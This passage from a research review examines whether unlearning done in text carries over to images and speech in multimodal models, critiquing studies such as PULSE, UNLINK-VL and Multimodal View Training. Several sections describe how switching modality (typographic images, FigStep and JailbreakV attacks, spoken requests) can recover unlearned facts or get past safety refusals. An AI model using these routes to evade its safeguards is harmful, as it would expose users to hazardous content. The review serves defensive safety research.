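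In *PULSE*, Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues (2025) had seen a milder version of the same pattern in LLaVA-1.5-13B. They taught the model facts about 100 invented people, then used gradient ascent to make it forget 50 of those people. The last column gives the score on MMBench, a general test of visual ability.

| Parts updated | Targets by picture | Targets by name | Retained by picture | Retained by name | MMBench |
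|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0 | 76.8 | 70.0 | 76.8 | 75.1 |
| Connector and backbone | 9.6 | 35.2 | 14.8 | 29.2 | 71.1 |
| Backbone only | 24.8 | 33.2 | 29.2 | 34.4 | 48.8 |

When the training included the connector, accuracy on the targets fell from 78.0 to 9.6 per cent for questions that used a picture, but only from 76.8 to 35.2 per cent for questions that used a name. Kawakami and colleagues suggest that the training may merely have broken the link between the image and the knowledge. General ability also fell less when the connector could change, which fits this explanation because breaking a link should disturb the backbone less than rewriting the knowledge stored there.

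However, the experiment doesn't isolate transfer from pictures to text, because the forget set contained five picture questions and five typed ones about each person. That makes the result more worrying, since the facts were harder to suppress when questions named the person, even though training had targeted typed questions too.

The unlearning also affected people the model should have remembered. When questions identified people by name, scores fell by 47.6 points for these people and by 41.6 points for the targets, so the drop in the text score is no evidence of targeted forgetting. The questions were multiple choice, and a score of 9.6 per cent is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. The model had probably stopped producing valid answers to many of the picture questions, which is different from no longer knowing the facts.

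### Does it matter how the model learned the fact?

Models learn most facts about famous people from both text and captioned pictures, so it is impossible to tell which source unlearning would need to block. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, separated the two sources by inventing 100 people and teaching Gemma-3-4B their names from either photographs or written descriptions of their appearance. They then tested the model on photographs and descriptions it had not seen.

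Learning carried over less well from descriptions to photographs than from photographs to descriptions. In runs that also taught the model a favourite number for each person, a model trained on descriptions could name everyone from a new description but only about 35 per cent from a photograph. A model trained on photographs could name everyone from a new photograph and 62 to 68 per cent from a description. Larger models learned more in both modalities, but the share that carried over hardly changed.

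To unlearn the names, Wen and colleagues retrained the model with different names for the same people, because gradient ascent had done too much damage. They then measured how often the model still gave the original names. When unlearning used the modality in which the model had learned the names, accuracy fell by similar proportions in both modalities. When unlearning used the other modality, the model kept most of its accuracy in the one it had learned from. For example, a model that had learned from photographs and unlearned from descriptions still recognised most of the people in photographs.

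UNLINK-VL suggests that this result doesn't apply generally. If it did, it would be reassuring for text unlearning, since models learn much of what they know from text. Wikidata facts such as birthplaces are surely more common in text than in pictures, yet unlearning them in text had almost no targeted effect on picture questions. One possible reason for the difference is that Wen and colleagues' description-trained model had no separate way to link a face to a name, because it had never been shown a photograph with a name attached. Its success with photographs depended entirely on what it had learned from the descriptions, so overwriting that knowledge removed its ability to answer from either text or photographs. A commercial model has been trained on many pictures of celebrities alongside text about them, and may have learned links from the pictures that text unlearning doesn't affect.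 The tasks also differ, since Wen and colleagues asked for a name and UNLINK-VL asks for a fact about someone.

Other studies with invented people have not settled which modality is better for unlearning. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*, were among the first to ask whether unlearning in text alone would make a model forget in both modalities. They fine-tuned models on 500 invented profiles, each with a generated portrait, and compared gradient ascent on text with gradient ascent on pictures and text together. In multiple-choice tests, text unlearning worked better on text-only questions, and combined unlearning worked better on questions with a picture. When the model had to write an answer or fill in a blank, text unlearning worked better whether or not the question included a picture.

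It is hard to conclude much from this, because the unlearning was barely selective. In LLaVA-1.5, gradient ascent on pictures and text lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 7.3 points for the people to be forgotten and 7.0 points for those to be kept. The model hadn't learned the profiles very well either. Before unlearning, it answered only 51.7 per cent of the questions about the targets correctly. Researchers still use the benchmark to test new methods, such as *CUSE* (2026).

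*UMU-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the same collection of profiles so that every fact has both a typed question and a picture question. Existing methods gave inconsistent results across the two, working best on typed questions after unlearning with text and on picture questions after unlearning with pictures. Wang and colleagues got better results on both by training on a mixture of text and pictures. Their finding agrees with UNLINK-VL that unlearning looks most effective when it is tested in the modality used for unlearning. However, the facts in UMU-Bench were taught in a short round of fine-tuning and may be easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

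Reversing a question can also recover a forgotten fact. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?*, taught models facts about 60 invented people and then made them forget five of those people. They asked some questions in reverse, giving a fact and asking whose it was. After unlearning with a version of MMUnlearner that edits only language weights, Qwen3-VL-8B could supply the fact for 4 per cent of the person-fact pairs it had previously known in both directions, but the person for 60 per cent. The sample is small, and Sun and colleagues note that other models can show the opposite pattern. Still, the model must have kept the association in some form to name the person.

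They also report that unlearning sometimes made models better at confirming that two pieces of evidence belonged to the same person. That result is weaker because the correct answer was always yes, so a model that had become more likely to say yes would show the same improvement.

### From biographies to hazardous knowledge

None of these studies tried to remove hazardous knowledge. UNLINK-VL and PPU-Bench are the closest, because their facts come from pretraining, as most hazardous knowledge does. The comparisons between modalities in PULSE, MLLMU-Bench and UMU-Bench, and in the work of Wen and Sun and their colleagues, all use facts about invented people that the researchers had recently taught the model.

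Kawakami and colleagues applied the same methods to 20 celebrities that LLaVA already knew, and the model lost more than 90 per cent of its MMBench score, compared with about 10 per cent at most for the invented people. They mention using adapters only for the invented people, so the training method could explain some of the difference. If pretrained knowledge is this entangled with everything else the model has learned, a developer would have to stop unlearning early to keep the model useful, which would leave more knowledge recoverable through another modality.

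How far the results apply also depends on what the picture contributes to the question. In the biographical tests, the picture identifies the subject and the typed text asks about it. A photograph of laboratory equipment with a typed question about its use works the same way, so UNLINK-VL is a fairly direct warning about such requests. With a typographic image, the model can read the subject's name, so text unlearning might carry over better than it does to photographs. The biographical results would then overstate the danger from typographic images.

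A model might reconstruct some hazardous knowledge from ordinary science, but it can't work out a singer's birthplace that way. A recovered birthplace is therefore stronger evidence than a recovered chemistry answer that unlearning hid the fact instead of removing it. The chemistry answer is equally useful to an attacker whether the model remembered it or reconstructed it.

Finally, the unlearning in UNLINK-VL was mild compared with what has been done for hazardous knowledge. Even after the strongest text unlearning, the model still answered half of the target questions when they used a name, whereas RMU brought accuracy on the WMDP biology questions close to guessing. Stronger unlearning might carry over more to other modalities, but the results for Qwen3-VL-8B don't suggest this. With all four methods, training every weight on text produced more selective forgetting than training adapters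 did when the questions used names, but less when they used pictures.

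## Does forgetting carry over to speech?

Text unlearning might carry over to speech more easily than to portraits, because a spoken question contains the same words as a typed one, while a portrait requires the model to identify the person being asked about. Kulshreshtha, Kaswan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal View Training* using Qwen3-Omni, a model that accepts text, speech and images. They taught it the invented authors in TOFU, then made it forget ten of them by training on typed questions with SimNPO, a variant of NPO. Afterwards they asked the same questions as text, in a synthetic voice and as pictures of printed words.

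Forgetting was weaker for spoken questions and pictures than for typed questions. Forget quality, the study's measure of forgetting, was 13.8 per cent for typed questions, 1.6 per cent for spoken ones and 1.2 per cent for pictures. These figures exaggerate the differences, and they are not the percentages of facts forgotten.

### What forget quality measures

For each question $q$ about a forgotten author, the measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to wrong answers and to the right one:

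$$R(q) = \frac{\Big(\prod_{k=1}^{K} P(\hat{a}_k \mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}_k|}\Big)^{1/K}}{P(\tilde{a} \mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

Here $\tilde{a}$ is a reworded version of the correct answer, $\hat{a}_1, \dots, \hat{a}_K$ are wrong answers, and the exponents $1/|a|$ adjust for answer length. The ratio is low when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong ones. Kulshreshtha and colleagues calculated it on 200 questions for both the unlearned model and a reference model that had never learned about the ten authors. They compared the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets came from the same distribution.

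With 200 questions in each set, a gap of 8 percentage points gives a p-value of about 54 per cent, 12 points gives 11 per cent, and 16 points gives 1.2 per cent. The scores for text and speech differ by a factor of nearly nine, but they correspond to gaps of roughly 12 and 16 points. The unlearned model was therefore only somewhat easier to tell apart from the reference model in speech than in text.

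A low score also doesn't show that the model still gives the forgotten answer. Kulshreshtha and colleagues don't say whether the reference model answered the same spoken and printed questions as the unlearned model or only typed ones. If it answered only typed ones, the unlearned model's trouble recognising speech or printed text would lower the score even if forgetting had carried over perfectly. This matters most for pictures, where the unlearned model scored only 32.1 per cent on material it was supposed to keep, compared with 61.5 in text and 54.0 in speech.

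### When a new answer doesn't reach speech

The same study found a much larger difference for knowledge editing, which replaces a fact instead of removing it. Kulshreshtha and colleagues trained the model to give new answers to 1,000 typed questions, using plain text training and three variants that reworded the questions or added noise to their internal vectors. On average, the new answer appeared in 96.0 per cent of replies to typed questions, 37.5 per cent of replies to spoken ones and 7.4 per cent of replies to pictures. (The score counts how much of the new answer's wording appears in the reply, so these shares are approximate.)

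The other replies did not necessarily give the old answer. The study does not score old answers separately, and many replies in its examples match neither the old answer nor the new one. For example, one edit changed a person's date of birth from 4 December 1899 to 20 September 1809. When Kulshreshtha and colleagues typed a reworded version of the question, the four text-trained models gave the years 1927, 1810, 1891 and 1902.

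Trouble recognising speech is unlikely to explain most of the drop for spoken questions. On unrelated questions, the edited models scored 15.9 per cent in speech, close to their 17.5 per cent in text. They scored only 6.1 per cent on pictures, so trouble reading the pictures may explain part of the drop there.

Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Speech Access After Text Updates with Frozen Affine Fields*, found a similar gap in Qwen2.5-Omni. They taught the model 14,267 facts through typed questions and answers. It then answered 91.9 per cent of the questions exactly right when they were typed, but 15.2 per cent when a synthetic voice asked them. For example, when asked for the capital of Kansas, it correctly answered "Topeka" to the typed question but "Manhattan" to the spoken one.

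Hsu and colleagues recovered a substantial part of the missing knowledge by adjusting one internal state while the model processed the speech, without changing its weights. The facts were therefore in the model, but spoken questions often failed to retrieve them. The experiment shows that a model's typed answers can change a lot while its spoken answers change much less. Text unlearning would fail to carry over to speech if removing knowledge had the same effect, but this experiment only added knowledge, so it doesn't show that forgotten knowledge survives in speech.

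### Training on all three forms

Kulshreshtha and colleagues' remedy is to turn every typed training question into speech and a printed picture, and to train on all three versions with the same target. They update only adapters in the language backbone. If $L_T$, $L_A$ and $L_I$ are the losses for text, audio and images, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \tau \log\left(\frac{e^{L_T/\tau} + e^{L_A/\tau} + e^{L_I/\tau}}{3}\right)$$

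A very large $\tau$ gives the three versions equal weight, while a small $\tau$ puts most of the weight on the version with the highest loss. The adaptive form of the method lowers $\tau$ from 1 to 0.1 during training, which shifts more weight to the modality with the highest loss.

The table gives forget quality in per cent for each kind of text training, before and after adding the adaptive remedy. NEFTune and SymNoise are the two methods that add noise.

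| Text training | Typed questions | Spoken questions | Printed pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 13.8 → 54.5 | 1.6 → 86.6 | 1.2 → 17.8 |
| With paraphrases | 13.8 → 8.8 | 1.7 → 11.2 | 1.4 → 2.3 |
| NEFTune | 20.2 → 46.6 | 5.2 → 54.5 | 3.0 → 14.2 |
| SymNoise | 25.8 → 71.3 | 11.2 → 86.6 | 4.0 → 11.2 |

Forget quality improved most for speech. For pictures, it rose only from 2.1 to 10.8 per cent on average according to the main text, although the detailed figures above average 2.4 and 11.4. Adding the remedy to paraphrases made forgetting slightly worse for typed questions and hardly helped with pictures. Results also varied between runs. With the original questions, the 54.5 per cent for typed questions had a standard deviation of 20 points over three runs.

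The spoken and printed results may be better than they would be on new inputs, because the test reused the training questions in the same synthetic voice and font, so the model had trained on essentially the same recordings and pictures. In the editing test, after the remedy, the new answer appeared in more than 99 per cent of replies to the training questions in every modality. When the questions were reworded, the average fell to 90.5 per cent in text, 84.4 in speech and 65.5 in pictures. Kulshreshtha and colleagues did not reword the questions in the unlearning test, and they leave other voices and fonts to future work.

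They also tried the remedy on four text-only language models, attaching speech and image encoders during training and removing them afterwards. Forget quality for typed questions rose by only 4.3 points on average, so the large gain in Qwen3-Omni may not be typical.

### Unlearning from speech itself

A developer could also make a model unlearn using spoken questions directly. In *Machine Unlearning for Speech Question Answering in Large Audio-Language Models*, Liu (2026) taught Qwen2.5-Omni private details about invented people, such as phone numbers and salaries, along with harmless facts such as their hobbies. All the questions were spoken. Liu then tried to remove the private details and tested the model with the same questions in new synthetic voices.

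Before unlearning, the model revealed the private detail in 49.4 per cent of its replies. Gradient ascent reduced this to 9.7 per cent, while accuracy on the harmless facts fell only from 65.3 to 62.1 per cent. Further training reduced leakage to 1.0 per cent, but accuracy on the harmless facts dropped to 37.0 per cent. A model that had never learned the private details leaked 0.7 per cent and answered 70.4 per cent of the harmless questions correctly, so unlearning came close to that model on privacy only by losing much of its accuracy on the harmless facts.

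Using new voices tests spoken unlearning better than reusing the training recordings, but Liu did not also test the questions in typed form. This matters because Liu trained the connector as well as the backbone, and typed questions bypass the connector. In PULSE, unlearning that included the connector suppressed answers to picture questions much more than answers to typed ones, and the same could happen with speech.

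### Does it matter whether a model listens or reads?

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied forgetting during further training rather than deliberate unlearning. They asked four audio-language models questions about pieces of music, such as the mood of a piece, and gave them either a recording or a written description of it. They first trained each model on both forms, then trained it to give wrong answers, and measured how much its answers about other pieces got worse.

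All four models' answers worsened more with written descriptions than with recordings. In Qwen2-Audio, the similarity between the model's answers and the correct ones fell by 0.289 with descriptions and 0.235 with recordings. In the other three models, the drop was between 12 and 61 per cent larger with descriptions.

These results concern understanding more than memory, since the recording or description in front of the model contains the evidence for the answer. They still offer a useful comparison of transfer, because Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen2-Audio on wrong answers in one form at a time. Their figures imply the following drops in similarity:

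| Wrong answers trained with | Drop with descriptions | Drop with recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Recordings only | 0.26 | 0.23 |

Most of the damage to the model's written answers therefore carried over in both directions. But after training on descriptions alone, the average log-probability of the words in the correct answer fell by about 0.52 when the model was given descriptions and by only 0.07 when it was given recordings. The correct answer remained almost as likely as before for recordings, even though the model's written answers about them had changed a good deal. This measure may understate the damage, because the model is given the earlier words of the correct answer, which makes the later ones easier to predict. If unlearning behaves in the same way, a test that checks only what the model writes could overstate how much forgetting has carried over.

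A recording of music is also very different from a spoken question. When Liu and colleagues had a synthetic voice read the descriptions aloud, the model's written answers got worse by about as much as with typed descriptions. The difference between the music and text results may therefore depend more on what the recording contains than on its being sound.

### A transcript inside the model

Several studies suggest that speech models turn speech into something like text before they answer. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found words from the transcript in the internal states of two speech models, Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. Removing the directions in those states that carried this text reduced accuracy to almost zero on every task, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it much less on tasks that depend only on the words.

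Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, found a similar stage in models trained on sequences that mix speech and text. In one model, the spoken word was among the ten most likely text tokens at some layer about 62 per cent of the time, though nobody had trained it to transcribe speech. Models with a clearer internal transcript tended to do better on spoken factual questions (rank correlation 0.70).

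If speech becomes text inside the model, text unlearning should work on it. One reason it might not is that the internal transcript is incomplete and sometimes wrong. For example, Sternberg and colleagues saw "lime" turn into "line". Billa extracted the text from Ultravox's last layer and gave it to a separate copy of the backbone. Only about a third of the decoded tokens appeared in the true transcript. The copy classified news stories by topic about as well as Ultravox did, but it answered only 33.1 per cent of common-sense questions correctly, compared with Ultravox's 66.9 per cent. A refusal that depends only on the topic of a request might therefore carry over to speech better than the loss of a particular fact.

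The transcript may also form too late. In Billa's two models, few recognisable words appeared before layer 20 of 32. In *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026) traced how another speech model, SpiritLM, recalls facts. Recall depended strongly on the subject's name in the early and middle layers when prompts were typed, but this effect was much weaker and more spread out when they were spoken. If a model hasn't formed the words by the layers that normally retrieve a fact, it may have to retrieve the fact in another way, which text unlearning may not have changed. However, the timing depends on the model. In one that Sternberg and colleagues examined, text tokens dominated from about the third layer until the last few, where speech tokens took over again.

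Parts of the model other than the backbone may also be involved. Chung, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models*, tried to change Qwen2-Audio's answers to spoken factual prompts by editing different parts of the model. Editing one layer of the backbone scored 64.1 on a combined measure of making the change, handling rewordings and leaving other facts alone. Editing one layer of the audio encoder scored 71.4, and editing both scored 77.6. These results show that the encoder, which unlearning on typed questions never uses, can strongly affect which fact the model gives. They don't prove that the encoder stores facts, since an edit there could simply make its output for one name resemble its output for another.

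None of these studies examined Qwen3-Omni or an unlearned model, so they offer possible reasons for the gap that Kulshreshtha and colleagues found but don't establish its cause.

### Harmful requests by voice

No one appears to have published a test of whether a harmful behaviour unlearned in text returns when it is requested by voice. The closest evidence comes from models with ordinary safety training. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that most of the models it tested were less safe with spoken instructions than with typed ones, and that the speaker's emotional tone could change the results considerably. For SALMONN-7B, switching from text to speech raised the rate of replies without a refusal by 67.1 per cent, but the rate of unsafe replies by only 4.5 per cent. Many of the extra replies were therefore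 probably harmless, perhaps because the model misunderstood the request.

The direction of an effect can vary between speech models. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training on harmless text made Audio Flamingo 3 comply with fewer harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-Omni, training on harmless text generally led to more compliance than training on the same material as audio.

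## Why does unlearning weaken between one kind of input and another?

Some speech models seem to form the words of a spoken question too late for the layers that usually retrieve facts. Pictures may cause a similar delay. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) found that many vision-language models identify what a picture shows only after the point where they would normally start to recall facts about it. Text unlearning might then fail on pictures because it changes a recall step that pictures bypass. Some evidence also suggests that training ties forgetting to the form of the question, and that unlearning mostly changes the model's final choice of answer. These three explanations could all apply to the same model.

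### Recognising the subject too late

A model asked which country the Perito Moreno Glacier is in only has to recall the fact. If the question shows a photograph of the glacier instead of naming it, the model has to identify the glacier first.

Venhoff and colleagues compared 14 models on both tasks, using pictures from Wikipedia. They discarded any question whose subject the model couldn't identify, so that the scores would measure recall rather than recognition. Eleven of the models recalled fewer facts from pictures than from names. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the five models they studied more closely, with and without an instruction to reason before answering.

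| Model | Name | Picture | Name, reasoning first | Picture, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |

For the LLaVA and Qwen models, the scores for names come from the original language model underlying each vision-language model. Some of LLaVA's loss could therefore come from facts that its language model forgot during later training, rather than from the use of pictures.

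To find where recall happens, Venhoff and colleagues added noise to the vectors for the name or the picture and estimated how much each layer's output contributed to the answer. When the question gave a name, the answer depended on early layers at the position of the name and middle-to-late layers at the end of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma also used both sets of layers for pictures, but the LLaVA models used only the middle-to-late set.

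They also trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations to identify which of 50 kinds of object a picture showed. The classifier did well from the first layers onwards in Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma, but did poorly until the middle-to-late layers in the LLaVA models.

A third experiment used 100 questions for each LLaVA model that its original backbone answered correctly from a name but the LLaVA model answered wrongly from a picture. Copying outputs from the backbone's early layers into the LLaVA model as it processed the picture corrected 35 per cent of the answers on average, compared with 16 per cent when the same outputs were copied to random positions. The backbone's early layers therefore supply something that LLaVA lacks.

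The experiment gives less support to the idea that timing is the only problem. Venhoff and colleagues also copied LLaVA's later states back into its earlier layers, which should let a subject recognised late pass through the layers it had missed. This corrected only 13 per cent of the answers, fewer than the random copying did. The early layers may be unable to use states in the form that later layers produce, but if timing were the only problem, the copying should have corrected more answers.

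None of these models had undergone unlearning, so the link to forgetting is a hypothesis. Text unlearning may mainly change how early layers respond to a name, and a picture that the model recognises only in later layers would avoid that change. This would also explain why factual unlearning carries over better from pictures to text than the reverse. Unlearning from pictures would change the later layers, which names also depend on.

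Late recognition does not easily explain the results on UNLINK-VL, the benchmark of real-world facts. Before unlearning, Qwen3-VL-8B answered its questions almost as well by picture as by name. Among the models that Venhoff and colleagues studied, those with such a small gap recognised pictures early. They did not test Qwen3-VL, but it probably does too, and text unlearning still had almost no targeted effect on its answers to picture questions. Late recognition may matter for LLaVA and similar models, but it may not be the main cause of the failure on UNLINK-VL, which is the clearest failure of transfer.

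A model may also recognise the subject but be unable to use what it knows. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, sorted the errors of four models, including Qwen3-VL-8B, by where they arose. They counted a subject as recognised if the model said yes to the right name and no to three wrong ones. When a model then answered the factual question wrongly, they asked it again with the name included. Comparing each model with itself avoids the problem of LLaVA's altered backbone. In all four models, some errors arose before recognition and others persisted after it.

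In newer models that reason at length before answering, most errors come from failing to recognise what is pictured. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, tested four such models on 1,257 questions about pictured subjects. On average, 76.3 per cent of the errors came from mistaking the subject for something else, and the models corrected 84.9 per cent of these when given the name instead of the picture. Such mistakes can't explain why models still answer picture questions with facts they were trained to forget. A model that takes Taylor Swift for another singer will usually give the wrong birthplace, which a test would count as successful forgetting. Misrecognition therefore makes text unlearning look more effective on pictures than it is.

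A model that reasons first can also write down the subject's name and use it to answer. This may be why Qwen2.5-VL's score on pictures rose from 28 to 43 per cent when it reasoned. If text unlearning is tied to the name, asking an unlearned model to identify the person before answering should make the forgetting carry over better to pictures. Comparing answers with and without this step on UNLINK-VL would need no further training.

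### Forgetting tied to the form of the question

Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose that training a model on a typed question changes its weights in two ways, one that affects the fact itself and one that affects only that form of question. They describe the two effects with a linear model. Their explanation doesn't depend on when the model recognises the subject.

The model starts from the log-probability of the correct answer and its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that log-probability fastest. For a typed question, the gradient is

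$$u_{\text{text}} = a + e$$

where $a$ is the content direction, which is the same however someone asks about the fact, and $e$ is the surface direction, which depends on the wording and modality. The two are perpendicular, $a$ has length 1 and $e$ has squared length $s$. A small change $\delta$ to the weights changes the log-probability by about $u \cdot \delta$.

Training on the typed question alone moves the weights along that question's own gradient. Unlearning moves them backwards, so $\delta = -b(a + e)$ for some positive $b$. The log-probability of the answer to the typed question then falls by

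$$b\,(a + e)\cdot(a + e) = b(1 + s)$$

Suppose that the same question asked through an image has the gradient $a + e'$, where $e'$ is perpendicular to both $a$ and $e$. The two forms of the question share only the content direction, so the log-probability for the image question falls by

$$b\,(a + e)\cdot(a + e') = b$$

The text update therefore reaches the image question at $1/(1+s)$ of its strength on text. If $s = 3$, that is 25 per cent.

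Adding a second form of the question to the training helps. If text and speech have surface directions that are perpendicular and equally large, training on both gives $\delta = -b(2a + e_1 + e_2)$. The log-probability falls by $b(2 + s)$ for each of the trained forms and by $2b$ for an image question, so the image question now gets

$$\frac{2b}{b(2+s)} = \frac{2}{2+s}$$

of the effect, or 40 per cent when $s = 3$. Both forms push the weights along the content direction, but only one pushes along each surface direction.

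Kulshreshtha and colleagues proved their result for learning a fact and then answering a typed paraphrase, which may keep part of the original surface direction. Applying it to forgetting, and to a new modality that keeps none of that direction, goes beyond what they proved. The approximation also treats the gradients as fixed while the weights change, which is reasonable for small changes but doubtful for unlearning that changes the weights a lot.

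During unlearning in Qwen3-Omni, they calculated the cosine similarity between each question's gradient and that of a reworded typed question about the same fact. A value of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated. The average was 0.67 for typed questions, 0.37 for spoken ones and 0.35 for questions printed in a picture. For questions about different facts, it was at most 0.05.

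If the gradients are equally long, the cosine equals the share of the update that carries over in the linear model. An update on typed questions would then affect spoken and printed questions a little over a third as strongly as typed ones. This figure may be too high for a model unlearned on text alone, because the measurements come from a model partway through training on all three forms, and that training may already have brought the gradients closer in direction.

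Results from UNLINK-VL look very similar to the linear model's, but this is probably a coincidence. After text unlearning with NPO on all the weights, the relative drop in accuracy was 78 per cent as large for paraphrased questions as for the original ones, and 34 per cent as large for questions with a picture. The linear model assumes that gradients for different facts are perpendicular, so forgetting one fact does not affect the others. But on picture questions in UNLINK-VL, the facts meant to be retained lost as much accuracy as the targets, so the drop seems to reflect general damage more than a shared content direction.

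The linear model also allows forgetting to transfer better from text to pictures than from pictures to text, or the reverse. The share that carries over depends on the size of the surface direction for the form of input used in unlearning, and it should be larger when that surface direction is smaller. Until someone measures the sizes for text and pictures separately, the model can fit either result.

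### A change in the final choice of answer

Unlearning may also change how the model responds to a request but leave its understanding of the request mostly intact. Balaji and colleagues measured how much their adapters had changed each layer of the backbone. The largest changes were in the final layers, 24 to 31, whether they had unlearned from text or from images. The text and image patterns were similar, with correlations from 0.55 for LLaVA to 0.71 for IDEFICS.

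To see whether the internal representations had changed as well, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA). This compares a layer's activations before and after unlearning, $X$ and $Y$, on the same set of inputs:

$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top} X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top} X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top} Y\|_F}$$

A CKA value of 1 means that the inputs are related in the same way as before unlearning. Balaji and colleagues calculated CKA separately for 100 harmful texts, 100 harmful images, 100 safe texts and 100 safe images. It stayed near 1 in the early and middle layers and fell sharply in the last ones, most of all for harmful inputs in the modality used for unlearning.

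In five of the six combinations of model and direction, a larger change in the representations of the other modality went with stronger transfer. The exception was text unlearning in LLaVA, which made the model refuse nearly all FigStep images even though CKA for harmful images was still 0.95. Balaji and colleagues conclude that transfer in LLaVA is a boundary effect, meaning that the model represents harmful images much as before, but its last layers now turn those representations into refusals.

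If that is right, the model can still give a harmful answer, and might do so whenever an image's representation falls on the other side of the boundary. This would fit with LLaVA failing to refuse most of the more varied typographic images.

But a CKA of 0.95 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the centring step subtracts the average activation, so CKA can't detect a shift that is the same for every input. If unlearning had moved the activations for all 100 harmful images by the same amount towards refusal, CKA would still have been 1. Training on a fixed refusal could well produce such a shift. Comparing the average activations before and after unlearning would show whether it did.

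### Which parts of the model matter?

Balaji and colleagues also repeated the image unlearning with adapters in different parts of each model. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, according to the classifier, for JailbreakV attacks and for typed requests.

| Parts trained | LLaVA-1.5, JailbreakV | LLaVA-1.5, typed | InstructBLIP, JailbreakV | InstructBLIP, typed | IDEFICS, JailbreakV | IDEFICS, typed |
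|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1 | 36.1 | 26.9 | 15.3 | 28.5 | 31.9 |
| Vision encoder | 45.7 | 36.1 | 17.5 | 16.7 | 23.9 | 31.9 |
| Connector | 36.3 | 36.1 | 38.0 | 27.8 | 6.5 | 31.9 |
| Backbone | 1.9 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 1.4 |
| Connector and backbone | 2.1 | 11.1 | 42.0 | 31.9 | 4.5 | 18.1 |

Training only the vision encoder or only the connector did not protect any of the models against typed requests. Balaji and colleagues take this as evidence that harmful behaviour resides in the backbone. But typed requests normally bypass the encoder and the connector, so changing those parts couldn't have affected the answers, wherever the behaviour resides, which is why the figures for LLaVA and IDEFICS are identical to the original ones. InstructBLIP's rates did change, possibly because the test gave that model a placeholder image with each typed request.

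Training only IDEFICS's connector cut the success rate on JailbreakV from 28.5 to 6.5 per cent. That result alone would suggest effective unlearning, but typed requests succeeded as often as before.

Training the connector along with the backbone had mixed effects. For InstructBLIP, Balaji and colleagues write that the result was identical to training the backbone alone, but their figures for typed requests are 31.9 per cent with the connector trained and 2.8 per cent without. The rate on JailbreakV also ended up higher than before unlearning, so this training run seems to have failed altogether. For IDEFICS, they suggest that changing the connector interfered with transfer, because the rate on typed requests was 18.1 per cent, compared with 1.4 per cent when only the backbone was trained. However, two runs that trained only the backbone gave quite different results, so much of the difference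 could be chance.

Balaji and colleagues attribute the differences between the three models to the design of their connectors. They argue that InstructBLIP's Q-Former and IDEFICS's cross-attention layers bind images closely to text, while LLaVA's simpler connector lets the backbone treat the two separately. They add that unlearning easily affects everything that passes through the Q-Former's 32 vectors, but its effect is spread thinly across IDEFICS's many cross-attention layers.

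This is plausible, but an explanation with two adjustable properties can fit almost any ranking of three models, and this ranking isn't stable between training runs. Balaji and colleagues propose a more specific measure, the total change in the connector's adapters when they trained only the connector. It was 13 for LLaVA, 60 for InstructBLIP and 162 for IDEFICS, and they say this explains how much unlearning each connector could support. But when measured by refusal matching, the success rate on JailbreakV fell by 36 per cent for LLaVA, 7 per cent for InstructBLIP and 95 per cent for IDEFICS. InstructBLIP doesn't fit the explanation, because its adapters changed more than LLaVA's but its success rate fell less.

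They also write that no change to the backbone can overcome LLaVA's loose connection between text and images. Yet their remedy trains only the backbone, and it almost closed LLaVA's gap, according to the classifier. To learn what the connector contributes, researchers would need to attach different connectors to the same encoder and backbone, and train each version several times.

### Why do the studies disagree about direction?

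Balaji and colleagues found that unlearning harmful behaviour carried over better from text to images than from images to text. Liu and colleagues, who built UNLINK-VL, found the opposite for unlearning facts. These results may conflict less than they appear to.

The comparison for facts is much better controlled than the one for harmful behaviour. Liu and colleagues used the same facts, models, methods and scoring in both directions, while Balaji and colleagues changed the training data and the test requests between directions. On Balaji and colleagues' more varied typographic images, the results for harmful behaviour show the same directional pattern as those for facts.

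Still, text unlearning seems to carry over to images better for harmful behaviour than for facts. When Yao and colleagues unlearned the same examples as captions and as pictures, unlearning from captions protected two models better against unsafe requests with pictures. In UNLINK-VL, by contrast, unlearning from pictures always reduced accuracy on picture questions more than unlearning from text did.

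One possible reason is that refusing is easier than forgetting. A model only has to detect something harmful in a request to refuse it, while the loss of a fact may depend on exactly how the model retrieves it. But Liu and colleagues' refusal training didn't reverse the direction. The table shows the relative percentage drop in Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy when they trained all the weights.

| Refusal training on | Questions by name | Questions by picture |
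|---|---|---|
| Text | 37.8 | 12.1 |
| Pictures | 24.4 | 40.9 |

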